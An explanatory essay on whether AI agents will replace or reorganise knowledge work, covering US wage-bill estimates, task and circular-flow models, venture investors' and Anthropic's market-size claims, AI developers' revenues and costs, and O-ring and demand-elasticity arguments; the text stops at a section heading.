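# Whether AI will automate knowledge work, and what that would do to demand and to the businesses that serve knowledge workers

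## Knowledge work, automation and the flow of income

Knowledge work is paid work that produces information or decisions, mostly at a computer. Examples include programming, accounting, law, design and customer support. Employers have long bought software to help knowledge workers. They can now also buy AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Since a company pays far more for its knowledge workers than for the software they use, an agent that does their work could be worth much more to it than another tool. Economists and investors disagree about how much knowledge work employers will give to agents, and about what would happen to total spending if many employers gave them a large share.

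Suppose a firm replaces ten financial analysts with AI agents. Financial and investment analysts in the United States earned an average of $116,800 a year in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), so ten of them cost about $1.17 million a year in wages. If the agents cost $200,000 a year and the firm also cancels ten software licences at $3,000 a year each, it is about $1 million a year better off. It can keep the money as profit, charge its clients less, or hire people to do something else.

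The analysts lose their salaries. Some will find similar jobs within weeks, and others will wait longer or take worse ones. The software company loses $30,000 a year because it uses per-seat pricing, charging customers for each employee with a login. If each analyst used to spend $70,000 a year on rent, food, childcare and other things, $700,000 a year of other people's sales is at risk until the analysts are earning again. The firm has no reason to count that loss, which economists call a demand externality. But the firm's million and the $200,000 it paid the AI company are still in the economy. Owners, staff, suppliers and clients now have that money, and the shops' sales depend on what they do with it.

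### How much knowledge work there is

The management writer Peter Drucker introduced the idea of the knowledge worker in 1959. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) defines knowledge work more precisely, as work whose know-how is mostly tacit. People acquire this know-how by watching what succeeds and what fails, and cannot write it down as a set of rules. That is why firms have needed analysts as well as spreadsheets. Ordinary business software automates mental work that a programmer can spell out, such as matching an invoice to an order. AI learns from examples, so it can also pick up some of the tacit know-how.

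Official statistics have no category for knowledge work, so any estimate of its size depends on which occupations one counts. Eight of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' broad occupational groups fit the definition reasonably well. For each group, the table shows the number of employees in May 2025, their mean pay, and the wage bill, which is the total employers pay them (the number of employees multiplied by mean pay).

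| Occupational group | Workers (millions) | Mean annual pay | Wage bill ($ trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 11.1 | $145,260 | 1.62 |
| Business and financial operations | 10.5 | $95,230 | 1.00 |
| Office and administrative support | 17.8 | $51,560 | 0.92 |
| Computer and mathematical | 5.3 | $120,080 | 0.63 |
| Architecture and engineering | 2.6 | $106,830 | 0.28 |
| Legal | 1.3 | $139,510 | 0.18 |
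| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 2.0 | $79,790 | 0.16 |
| Life, physical and social science | 1.5 | $94,600 | 0.14 |
| These eight groups | 52.1 | about $94,600 | 4.93 |
| All occupations | 155.5 | $69,770 | 10.85 |

By this count, roughly a third of American employees do knowledge work, and they earn about 45 per cent of all wages. The count includes office support, which covers some 329,000 mail carriers as well as clerks and secretaries. Office support is the country's largest occupational group, at 11.4 per cent of employment, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Major occupational groups as a percentage of total employment, May 2025* (2026). Without it, the count drops to 34.4 million people, but the wage bill falls only to about $4 trillion. The count leaves out teachers and clinicians, although they also work with knowledge, because so much of their work happens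 in front of a pupil or a patient. The wage figures exclude overtime, many bonuses, employers' spending on benefits, and everyone who is self-employed, so employers' full cost is higher than $4.93 trillion.

Headcount is a poor guide to total wages. The country has 2.6 million customer service representatives and 1.7 million software developers, but the developers earn about $250 billion in total, roughly twice the representatives' $121 billion.

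Broader definitions give much larger numbers. In another set of figures, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put management, professional and related occupations at 43.8 per cent of the 161.3 million people employed in 2024, or about 71 million, and that category does include teachers and clinicians. Ide and Talamàs cite a count of more than 100 million Americans in "cognitive or knowledge-based roles". The choice of definition alone can therefore double an estimate of what AI could be worth. The narrower count of 52 million is closer to work that consists mainly of handling information at a desk. It also reflects staffing before the latest agents, since the Bureau built its May 2025 estimates from surveys going back to November 2022.

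### The task model

Economists usually model automation as machines taking over tasks, the units of work that make up a job. A job disappears only when machines take over all of its tasks, or so many that an employer can divide the rest among fewer people.

Suppose an analyst at a firm needs 40 hours to produce a report on a company: 20 to collect figures and build the spreadsheet, and 20 to question the company's managers, form a judgement and write it up. If an AI agent takes over the first 20 hours of work and clients order the same number of reports, the firm needs half as many analysts. This is displacement, in which people lose work or are not hired because a machine now does tasks that people did.

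But the report is also cheaper to make now, and clients may order more reports if the price falls. The increase depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent costs next to nothing and the firm passes on the whole saving, so that the price halves. With a constant elasticity of 1, clients order twice as many reports, and the analysts' total hours stay the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, orders rise by about 41 per cent and the analysts' hours fall by 29 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, orders quadruple and the firm needs twice as many analysts. These results assume that each report still needs 20 hours of a person's work. If agents do all 40 hours, extra orders create no work for the analysts, whatever the elasticity.

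New tasks may also appear, since somebody has to check the agents' figures, and clients who can now afford reports may want things nobody offered before. Ide and Talamàs trace both the displacement of labour and the creation of new tasks through earlier economics. Joseph Zeira showed in 1998 how automation can lower labour's share of income as an economy develops. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argued in 2018 that automation, by pushing wages down, also encourages the creation of tasks in which people have the advantage. Related research by David Autor, Acemoglu and others, published in 2003 and 2011, dealt with computers and robots, which took over work that engineers could reduce to rules, mostly work done by middle-skilled employees. How well those lessons apply to tacit know-how is disputed.

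Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, gives one account of when new tasks keep appearing. He starts from the puzzle that AI assistants seem to help beginners most, yet employment of young workers has fallen in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Whether AI is cheaper than a human determines what a single firm will do, but Garicano argues that for a whole economy one has to ask what remains scarce once AI is plentiful.

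In his model, every solved problem is worth 1, and an AI working alone solves some fraction of the problems it attempts, say 0.8. Someone has to turn each messy need into a well-defined task by specifying the job, supplying the data and checking the result. If this work costs 0.3, each new task leaves a surplus of 0.5, and firms keep creating tasks until computing capacity runs short. People then earn wages because their time saves computing. If the work costs 0.9, nobody creates new tasks. If there is also more computing capacity than the existing tasks can use, and the AI is autonomous, meaning it can finish a task with no person involved, then AI takes over those tasks and people who know less than it lose their work. If every task still needs a person to exercise judgement or answer for the result, everybody keeps working, but the pay of experts and novices moves closer together.

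The model is useful for correcting arguments that reason from one firm's costs. But it cannot show whether there would be a shortage of customers, because it sets the value of a solved problem at 1 regardless of who receives the income or whether they spend it.

### The circular flow of income

Whatever one person spends, another receives, which economists call the circular flow of income. Suppose an economy has no government or foreign trade, and its firms sell $100 of goods and services a year. They pay $60 of that in wages and $40 to their owners. Wage earners spend 90 cents of each dollar they receive, and owners spend 50 cents. These fractions are their marginal propensities to consume, meaning the share of an extra dollar of income that a person spends rather than saves. Now suppose automation moves $10 from wages to profits while the firms produce as much as before.

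| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $60 | $50 |
| Profits | $40 | $50 |
| Spending out of wages | $54 | $45 |
| Spending out of profits | $20 | $25 |
| Total household spending | $74 | $70 |
| Saving | $26 | $30 |

Before the change, households buy $74 of the $100 that firms have to sell. Firms can sell the remaining $26 only if somebody spends the savings, for instance a company that borrows them to build a warehouse or a data centre. If companies invest $26, aggregate demand (total spending on goods and services) is $100 and firms sell everything they make.

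After the change, investment has to reach $30 to do the same. If it stays at $26, firms sell only $96 worth. The missing $4 is the $10 that changed hands multiplied by 0.4, the difference between the two propensities (0.9 and 0.5). Firms that sell less also pay out less, so households cut their spending again. If nothing interrupted this process, sales would fall in smaller and smaller steps and settle near $87.

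In a real economy, several things might interrupt this process. Investment may rise, since AI needs chips, buildings and power stations. Competition may force firms to pass on the $10 as lower prices, so that the remaining wages buy more. Governments can spend more, and central banks can make borrowing cheaper. The people who lost their jobs may produce something new, bringing the economy's output above $100. And if owners spent 90 cents of each dollar, as wage earners do, shifting income to them would not change household spending.

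In the little economy the labour share, the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits, has dropped from 60 to 50 per cent. Most of the rest goes to the owners of capital as profits, dividends, rents and interest (Axios, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). The American labour share is now at a record low on more than one measure. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, which puts 2026 on course to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for the second quarter is higher, at 52.8 per cent (*Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*), because its series, which begins in 1947, compares labour compensation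 with the output of the nonfarm business sector alone (Nordqvist, *U.S. businesses produced more per hour*, 2026).

AI is a poor explanation for these records. The labour share falls whenever productivity or prices grow faster than wages, and Liberty Street Economics' *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, dates the drops to the 2000s and then to the years after the pandemic. Richard Audoly, one of the economists behind that analysis, told S&P Global (2026) that the share seems to be coming down "across all industries", which would be surprising if AI in offices were the main cause. Another economist in the S&P Global report said that the gains increasingly go to corporate profits and to high-income households that own stocks. If those households spend a smaller part of each extra dollar than wage earners do, AI that replaced knowledge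 workers would add to a shift of some 25 years in income away from the people more likely to spend it.

### Four views of where this leads

Most of the debate falls into four positions.

- AI will take over most of the pay of knowledge workers, so that companies selling AI collect money that employers now spend on salaries.
- Employers will reorganise knowledge work and keep people in it, because AI takes over some tasks while others remain and new ones appear.
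- Firms that replace their workers will together shrink the demand on which all of them rely, even though each firm gains by acting alone.
- Spending will move to other goods, other firms and other workers as the savings reach people through profits, lower prices and investment.

The takeover view and the reorganisation view differ on how many tasks an agent can finish unsupervised, how much more analysis, software or legal advice customers would buy at a lower price, and how readily firms would find new work for people. The takeover view also depends on AI companies being able to charge close to the salaries they displace. If competition among them drives the price of an agent down to the cost of running it, most of the saving goes to employers and their customers, and a wage bill of $4.93 trillion is a poor guide to what AI companies can earn.

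On both the shrinking-demand view and the moving-spending view, AI may replace a great many people. The views differ on who ends up with the money, how much of each dollar those people spend, whether investment absorbs what they save, and how long displaced workers go without pay. Someone can therefore expect AI to take over nearly all of an analyst's work and still expect shops to do well, or expect only modest replacement and worry about demand because the replacement happens all at once.

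## The case that AI will take over the pay of knowledge workers

Sequoia Capital is one of the venture capital firms (investors in young companies) that promote the view that AI will take over knowledge workers' pay. Its essay *Services* gives the example of a company that might pay $10,000 a year for QuickBooks, a bookkeeping program, and $120,000 for an accountant to close the books. A start-up with a better bookkeeping program can compete for the $10,000, while one whose AI agent closes the books can also ask for part of the $120,000.

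For decades, software companies sold to offices without reaching the larger sum spent on workers' pay. In *Input Coffee, Output Code*, Rampell (2024) explains this by describing most business software as a digital filing cabinet. Workday replaced drawers of personnel files, Zendesk replaced paper support tickets, and Salesforce replaced the Rolodex. Clerks no longer had to fetch folders, but the accounting department employed as many people as before, and the software company charged for each of them. Now another piece of software can use the filing cabinet. Rampell, who invests for Andreessen Horowitz, put spending on enterprise software at $300 billion a year and white-collar pay at "many, many trillions".

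Dismissing staff is slow and disruptive, so Sequoia advises founders to begin with work that companies already buy from outsiders. A company that pays a law firm to draft non-disclosure agreements already has a budget and expects a finished document, so it can move to an AI supplier by changing vendors. A start-up called Crosby sells the finished agreement to the company that needs it, whereas Harvey, another legal AI company, began by selling a tool to law firms. Sequoia thinks Crosby's position is safer because a better AI model makes finished work cheaper to produce but may make a tool redundant.

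After winning the outsourced work, such companies are supposed to move on to what employees do. Sequoia divides that work into "intelligence" and "judgement". Intelligence means following rules, however complex, such as those for matching a doctor's notes to some of about 70,000 billing codes. Judgement comes from experience and taste, and is used to decide things like which feature a product needs next. Sequoia expects AI systems to acquire judgement too, as they collect data about what good decisions look like.

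The takeover view depends on AI learning to make decisions, because much of the pay for knowledge work goes to people who make them. Managers alone earn about a third of the $4.93 trillion in wages paid to American knowledge workers. Sequoia gives no evidence that AI systems are learning to do what managers do. It classes management consulting as mostly judgement and names no start-up well placed to automate it.

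The market could also be larger than today's wages, because some work goes undone when people are too expensive or take too long to train. Rampell gives the example of mortgage brokers, whom lenders needed in large numbers when interest rates fell in 2021 but not after rates rose. According to Sequoia, large companies negotiate seriously with only their top 20 per cent of suppliers because the rest aren't worth an employee's time. An AI agent could negotiate with the others without taking work from any employee.

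### How investors built the estimates

One of the more detailed estimates comes from *AI leads a service as software paradigm shift*, by Foundation Capital, which invests in start-ups. The firm puts the opportunity at $4.6 trillion within five years. Half of that, $2.3 trillion, is the world's annual pay for sales and marketing, software engineering, security and human resources. Sales and marketing staff account for $1.1 trillion of this pay, and more than 30 million software engineers and data scientists for nearly $1 trillion. The other half is spending on outsourced services, a figure Foundation Capital credits to the research firm Gartner.

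The outsourcing half of the estimate overstates current spending. Gartner put worldwide spending on IT services at $1.5 trillion in 2024 and expected it to reach $2.3 trillion by 2028, so Foundation Capital appears to have used the forecast. Using the 2024 figure and adding about $0.3 trillion for business process services such as data entry brings the whole estimate to roughly $4.1 trillion. That total probably includes some money twice. When a bank pays an Indian outsourcing company to maintain its software, part of the fee goes to engineers' salaries, which the salary half already includes because it covers engineers worldwide.

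Sequoia's best-known figure is that companies spend six dollars on services for every dollar they spend on software, but its essay gives no source. The essay lists ten kinds of work with a market size for each, from $20–25 billion for routine legal documents to $300–400 billion for management consulting. The sizes total between $1.1 trillion and $1.4 trillion. The list is rough, since some entries cover only outsourced work in the United States and others name no country. Sequoia also calls both insurance brokerage and recruitment the largest market on the list, although its figure for consulting is higher than for either.

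*The AI Workforce is Here*, from a third venture firm, NFX, compares the more than $5 trillion that American businesses spend on knowledge workers with the about $230 billion they spend on business software. NFX calls this a "very rough calculation" and shows no workings, but the $5 trillion is close to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' wages for the eight occupational groups. The comparison works out at nearly $22 of pay for each dollar of software. Sequoia's ratio is six, and the difference probably reflects what each firm counted, since companies buy some services from outside and pay employees for the rest.

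In August 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would tell investors its addressable market (the total spending it says its products could compete for) was worth more than $30 trillion a year. Dina (2026), in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, explains that Anthropic reached the number by considering all the work AI models could complete, whereas a software company would normally count software sales. The 191 technology companies in the S&P 1500 share index had combined revenue of $2.4 trillion in the previous year, less than a twelfth of Anthropic's figure.

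Office work in the United States cannot account for $30 trillion, because Americans in all occupations earn a total of $10.85 trillion in wages. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic wants investors to believe its 'total addressable market'*, puts world output at $120 trillion. If workers everywhere receive about half of output, as they do in America, the world's labour income is about $60 trillion, and $30 trillion is half of it. To reach $30 trillion, AI would have to be able to do most of the world's knowledge work and a good deal of other work.

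Alex Brunicki, a venture investor whom Nolan interviewed, expects professional investors to treat the $30 trillion figure as a mission statement and to build their own forecasts from Anthropic's contracts and products. *Anthropic claims a potential $30T market* (Sahoo, 2026) cites a reported Anthropic revenue target of $190–200 billion for 2028, about 0.65 per cent of the claimed market. Nolan gives a similar target but dates it to the end of the decade.

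Almost everyone behind these estimates sells AI or invests in companies that do. Foundation Capital and NFX use companies they own stakes in as examples, Sequoia's essay ends by inviting founders to get in touch, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. The wage figures may still be right, and official statistics support NFX's total. But each of these firms has a reason to present an entire wage bill as an opportunity, and none of them works out how much of it a seller of AI could collect.

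### From wages to revenue

Suppose a business pays a person $100 to do a task, and an AI company offers to do it equally well for $10, with nobody needed to check the result. The business accepts and keeps the $90 it saves, or passes some of it to its customers through lower prices. Only a tenth of the lost wages has become AI revenue.

Total spending on the task can still grow if the price elasticity of demand is above 1. If the elasticity is a constant e, the quantity bought is proportional to the price raised to the power −e. Spending is price times quantity, so it is proportional to the price raised to the power 1 − e, and a change of price multiplies spending by

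(new price / old price)^(1 − e).

For a 90 per cent price cut, the ratio of prices is 0.1. The table uses this ratio for a market in which people used to do 1,000 of these tasks a year for $100,000.

| Elasticity | Tasks bought at $10 | Total spending | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | $10,000 | × 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 3,162 | $31,623 | × 0.32 |
| 1 | 10,000 | $100,000 | none |
| 1.5 | 31,623 | $316,228 | × 3.2 |

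So the old wage bill is neither a forecast of AI revenue nor a ceiling on it.

Demand surely responds to price more for some tasks than for others. A company closes its books a fixed number of times a year and files one set of tax returns, so it has little use for ten times as much of either. It might want much more software, or want someone to read every supplier contract. NFX expects demand for many services to surge as they become cheaper, and gives the example of an AI tutor that costs about an eightieth as much as a schoolteacher. At that price, spending on tutoring would stay the same only if people bought about 80 times as much of it.

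An elasticity that is plausible for one task may be impossible for all tasks together. If the 90 per cent cut applied to the whole $4.93 trillion wage bill, spending would fall to about $1.6 trillion with an elasticity of 0.5 and rise to $15.6 trillion with an elasticity of 1.5. The higher figure is nearly half of the American economy's annual output of about $32.5 trillion. When one service becomes cheaper, buyers can spend more on it by taking money from elsewhere in their budgets. If all knowledge work became cheaper at once, they would have to give up a large part of everything else they buy to raise spending that much. This leaves aside whether displaced workers could afford to buy anything.

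The $10 price was an assumption, and the AI company may prefer a different one. Suppose each task costs the company $5 in computing and it has no rivals. With an elasticity of 0.5, its annual profit would be about $95,000 if it charged just under $100 and about $16,000 if it charged $10. It would therefore keep its price close to the wage, and the takeover view would be nearly right about revenue. With an elasticity of 1.5, it would make more by charging $10, for a profit of about $158,000, so even a monopolist would cut its price sharply.

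If the seller has rivals, each company can win customers by charging slightly less than the others until the price approaches $5. Revenue is then about $22,000 if the elasticity is 0.5 and $447,000 if it is 1.5, but in both cases almost all of it is spent on computing, so even a very large market can yield little profit. The wage may also fall. Once AI has displaced many of the people who used to do the task, some of them will offer to do it for $60, and even a monopolist could not then charge $100.

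### What could hold prices up

NFX assumes that sellers will keep most of what they charge. It puts profit margins at under 30 per cent for service businesses and above 80 per cent for software companies, and it expects AI to give services the margins of software. At an 80 per cent margin, a task priced at $10 costs the seller $2. A rival could charge $5 and still have a margin of 60 per cent, so NFX's forecast depends on something stopping rivals from undercutting sellers.

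Only a few companies may be able to build models good enough for the work. Anthropic has had some of the advantage of having few competitors. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, it spent $2.51 on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, and 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026. Customers were by then paying about twice what the computing cost. Parekh expects OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, to consider that margin when it sets its own prices.

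Anthropic's lead has already proved hard to keep. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI but warned that its lead could be fleeting, since Google was raising $80 billion for AI infrastructure. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, then grew by less than 50% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown to a period when users disliked several of Anthropic's models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. He also mentions a possible seasonal dip and thinks growth has probably recovered since. If he is right about the models, customers can switch suppliers within months, which makes it hard for any one developer to charge nearly as much as a knowledge worker's salary.

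Scarce computing power would also keep prices up, because a company that cannot get more chips has no reason to undercut its competitors. But much of the gain would then go to the owners of the chips and data centres. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the change to computing capacity rented on short contracts. Sahoo cites an estimate by Stephen Ju, an analyst at UBS, that Anthropic will pay Google about $76 billion in 2027. That is more than a year's revenue for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate.

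Trust may do more than technology to keep prices up. A lawyer who uses an AI tool is still responsible for the contract, but a company that sells finished contracts takes on that responsibility itself. Customers who cannot easily tell a good tax return from a bad one may pay extra for a supplier with a long record, and licensing rules for accountants keep some newcomers out. But the company that earns this premium need not be the one that built the model. An AI-run accounting firm could charge close to the old fee and buy its AI from whichever developer is cheapest.

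Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make that easier. Thomson Reuters, the legal and news information company, built its own model on Qwen, a free model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sahoo puts the cost of the programme at about $40 million over two years, including a reported $450,000 for the final training run. Thomson Reuters' legal assistant still runs mostly on Anthropic's Claude, but the company now has an alternative when it negotiates. Brunicki told Nolan that cheaper models of this kind could easily reduce Anthropic's share of the market.

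One published price suggests that sellers of AI may charge far less than the wage for the same work. Intercom, which makes customer service software, charges 99 cents for each query its AI agent resolves, according to Foundation Capital's *A System of Agents brings service as software to life*. American customer service representatives earn about $22 an hour on average. If a representative settled six queries an hour, each would cost about $3.70 in wages, and Intercom's price would be about a quarter of that. Intercom also defines "resolved" generously, since a query counts if the customer leaves the conversation without asking for a person. Foundation Capital argues that companies can book such an agent as a personnel cost, which would let the seller be paid from the salary budget. That may make the agent easier to sell, but buyers can still compare its price with those of other agents.

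### What AI developers earn

Anthropic disclosed its accounts on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its sale of shares. Parekh's summary gives revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. Revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), citing an updated filing, reports $17 billion for the third quarter alone.

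At the third quarter's rate, annual revenue would be $68 billion. Bloomberg had already reported an annual rate of more than $65 billion at the end of July, so much of the quarter's growth seems to have come early. According to Sacra, which researches private companies, about 11,900 business customers that each spent at least $100,000 provided 74 per cent of revenue in the year to September. They spent an average of about $2.2 million each, enough to employ around 19 financial analysts.

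Brookhart, Huang and Patel (2026) estimate in *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* that Anthropic and OpenAI together were earning at a rate of about $100 billion a year in July. The table compares that amount with the markets that investors and Anthropic describe.

| Market | Size ($ billion a year) | $100 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise software (Rampell) | 300 | 33% |
| Ten kinds of service work (Sequoia Capital) | 1,140–1,400 | 7–9% |
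| Pay in four functions and outsourcing (Foundation Capital) | 4,600 | 2.2% |
| Wages in eight American occupational groups | 4,930 | 2.0% |
| Anthropic's reported market | 30,000 | 0.3% |

The $100 billion figure mixes two accounting methods. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic records the whole payment as revenue and treats Amazon's share as a cost, while OpenAI records only what it keeps from sales through Microsoft. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* warns that this makes the two companies hard to compare directly, though it finds Anthropic's growth exceptional under either method. Both companies also sell worldwide, so comparing their revenue with American wages alone makes it look larger than it should.

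A third of Rampell's software market is a remarkable amount of revenue for an industry whose leading company earned $41 million in 2023. If AI revenue grows past what companies spend on all software, the money will have to come from another budget, and payroll is the largest available. But the revenue so far does not show that employers are paying AI companies instead of workers. Parekh credits Anthropic's growth mainly to Claude Code and Claude Cowork, and a programmer who uses Claude Code all day adds to Anthropic's revenue while still drawing a salary.

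Companies have adopted AI most widely for programming. Sequoia attributes more than half of all professional use of AI tools to software engineering. Yet Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined revenue, only some of which comes from programming, equals about a tenth of the nearly $1 trillion that Foundation Capital estimates the world's software engineers and data scientists earn. Either AI does a small part of their work or it does a larger part very cheaply, and we can't tell which from revenue alone.

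Anthropic has nevertheless committed to more spending than a software market could hardly be expected to support. Rijo puts its computing commitments at $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. According to Parekh, they include five-year leases for Google's AI chips worth around $161 billion, or about $32 billion a year. Some commitments may be flexible. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, examined seven contracts worth $630 billion in the October prospectus and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70 per cent of them by value, so it owes about $441 billion regardless of customer demand. The company has some room for error, with $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

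The share price is also justified only if revenue grows well beyond today's. Rolfes (2026), in *Anthropic*, calculated in June that the company's valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030, with 40 to 50 per cent left after the direct costs of providing the service. In November, Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Scaling Rolfes' figures proportionally gives roughly $540–700 billion a year. That is only 11 to 14 per cent of the American wage bill for knowledge work, so the valuation doesn't require a market close to $30 trillion. But it is about twice Rampell's figure for all enterprise software, and Anthropic would have to earn it while competing with OpenAI, Google and models that are free to download.

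## The case that knowledge work will be reorganised, not replaced

In May 2026, three months before the reports of Anthropic's $30 trillion market, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a less drastic future. If AI automates 90 per cent of a job, he said, then "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". The remaining work could grow to fill the day, and people would keep their jobs and get far more done. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that lawyers in this position might find that there is less legal work to do, and that firms need fewer of them. He thinks either could happen, depending on the job.

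Measures of AI exposure count how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up, so they cannot settle whether the work will be reorganised or replaced. A well-known 2023 study found that AI could affect at least half the tasks of about 19 per cent of American workers, counting a task as exposed if AI would at least halve the time it takes. Imas writes in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that people who hear a job is 80 per cent exposed tend to picture 80 per cent of it disappearing. That picture leaves out what happens to the rest of the job, how much more customers buy, and what else people find to do.

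### Tasks that remain as bottlenecks

The economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory describes production in which one badly done task can ruin the value of all the others. He named it after the rubber seal that failed in the cold and caused the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986. Similarly, a contract with nine excellent clauses may be worthless if a court won't enforce the tenth.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply this idea to a worker with a fixed number of hours to divide among her tasks. The value of her output is the quality of every task multiplied together, and the quality of each task she does herself is proportional to the time she gives it. Suppose she has n tasks and does each to quality q, and a machine takes over k of them and does each to quality θ. She spreads her hours over the tasks she has left, so

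output after ÷ output before = (θ/q)^k × (n/(n − k))^(n − k).

A lawyer might prepare a contract in ten tasks, spending an hour on each. If AI takes over nine, she can spend all ten hours on the tenth, the negotiation. If the AI is as good as she was at the nine tasks, her output is worth ten times as much. Even if it does each of them only about 78 per cent as well, the extra attention to the negotiation slightly outweighs the loss. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism, and it can raise a worker's pay when a machine takes over part of her job. They conclude that exposure scores, which add up tasks, overstate displacement when tasks depend on each other in this way.

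The direction of the result is more believable than its size. If the AI took over only five of the ten tasks, the formula would make the lawyer's output 32 times as valuable, which is implausibly large. Ten hours of preparation surely don't make a negotiation ten times as good as one hour does. If quality rose with the square root of time, handing over nine tasks would make the lawyer's output only 3.2 times as valuable. Some clients also have no use for a better contract. A company that needs a routine non-disclosure agreement wants a sound one quickly and won't pay for nine more hours of thought. The mechanism probably matters most in work such as litigation or corporate strategy, where clients will pay for improvement almost without limit.

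The number of tasks in a job also affects whether a firm has reason to automate them. Imas supposes that automating one task costs a firm $10 million. If the job has 19 other tasks that only people can do, the firm still needs the worker. If the task is the last one that needs a person, the firm saves the whole salary, so it has much more reason to spend the money. Imas therefore worries more about long-haul truck drivers, whose job is mostly one task, than about management consultants, who research, analyse, present, coordinate and reassure clients. But some knowledge workers also do mostly one task, such as customer service representatives who answer billing questions all day.

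### Growth in demand when services get cheaper

Suppose AI takes over tasks that fill 90 per cent of the working time in a job, at almost no cost. Each unit of the service then needs a tenth as much labour, so employment falls unless customers buy at least ten times as much. If the price also falls to a tenth, the quantity sold rises by a factor of 10^e, where e is the price elasticity of demand. The quantity rises tenfold if e is 1, the same elasticity at which total spending stayed constant in the earlier revenue example.

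An elasticity of 1 is enough to keep employment steady only if the price falls by the same percentage as the labour needed. The price also covers offices, software, insurance and profit. Suppose a report sells for $1,000, of which $600 pays for labour and $400 for everything else. Cutting the labour by 90 per cent saves $540, so the price can fall by only 54 per cent, to $460. The table shows how many people the industry would employ for every 100 it employed before.

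| Elasticity | Price falls to a tenth | Price falls from $1,000 to $460 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 15 |
| 1 | 100 | 22 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 47 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 103 |

In the second case, the elasticity of demand has to be almost 3 to keep everyone employed. The largest numbers in the first case are not forecasts, since no market stays that responsive while the price falls by 90 per cent. If the firm or its AI supplier keeps the saving, the price doesn't fall, and cheaper production brings in no new customers.

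Better quality lowers the price elasticity of demand required. If the lawyer's extra attention doubled the number of contracts clients wanted at any given price, cutting the price to a tenth would only need to multiply sales by five, and an elasticity of 0.7 would be enough. Extra attention and growing demand therefore reinforce each other. But they also use the same hours, because a lawyer who spends all ten hours on one negotiation has none left for the extra clients.

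Gans gives bank tellers as a precedent. Cash machines took over much of their work but also made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches, and the remaining tellers spent more time dealing with customers. The precedent is less comforting for knowledge work as a whole, because customers can hardly buy ten times as much of every service at once.

### New tasks for people

If demand doesn't grow enough to keep workers employed, new tasks would have to make up the difference. With an elasticity of 0.5, a price cut to a tenth of the former level would leave 68 of every 100 workers needing other work. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the creation of new tasks the reinstatement effect. In Garicano's model, this effect depends on the cost of turning messy needs into well-defined tasks. He adds that governments and firms can lower that cost through rules on liability and access to data, and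 through better ways to check work and pay for it. He expects plenty of unmet needs in fields such as personalised education and continuous medical care.

AI itself creates some of the new tasks. Gans imagines a hospital where radiologists classify images and advise other doctors, while a separate technical employee handles quality assurance. Once AI reads the images, someone has to monitor the AI. The hospital could give that work to the radiologists, or hire a specialist to do it and let a senior clinician concentrate on advising doctors. A study that assumes job descriptions stay the same would miss much of this change.

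People can still lose work when jobs are reorganised. Gans describes research by David Autor and Neil Thompson on what happens to expertise when tasks disappear. If software takes over accounting clerks' routine bookkeeping, the clerks are left with handling exceptions, solving problems and dealing with clients. Fewer people can do that work, so wages may rise while employment falls. If software instead takes over the hardest part of a job, more people can do the rest, so employment may rise while wages fall. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, also finds that a senior job can survive while the junior job that used to include the automated task disappears.

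Occasionally a whole occupation disappears. The United States had 350,000 telephone switchboard operators in 1950, and the job no longer exists, according to Conversable Economist's *Can AI tools be pro worker* (2026), a post by the managing editor of an economics journal. The editor's own job changed a great deal when the internet arrived, but it survived and may even have improved. The contrast fits Imas's point about narrow jobs, since an operator mostly connected calls and an editor does many different things. New work appeared in other occupations for the people who would once have become operators.

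### Hulten's theorem and Acemoglu's estimate

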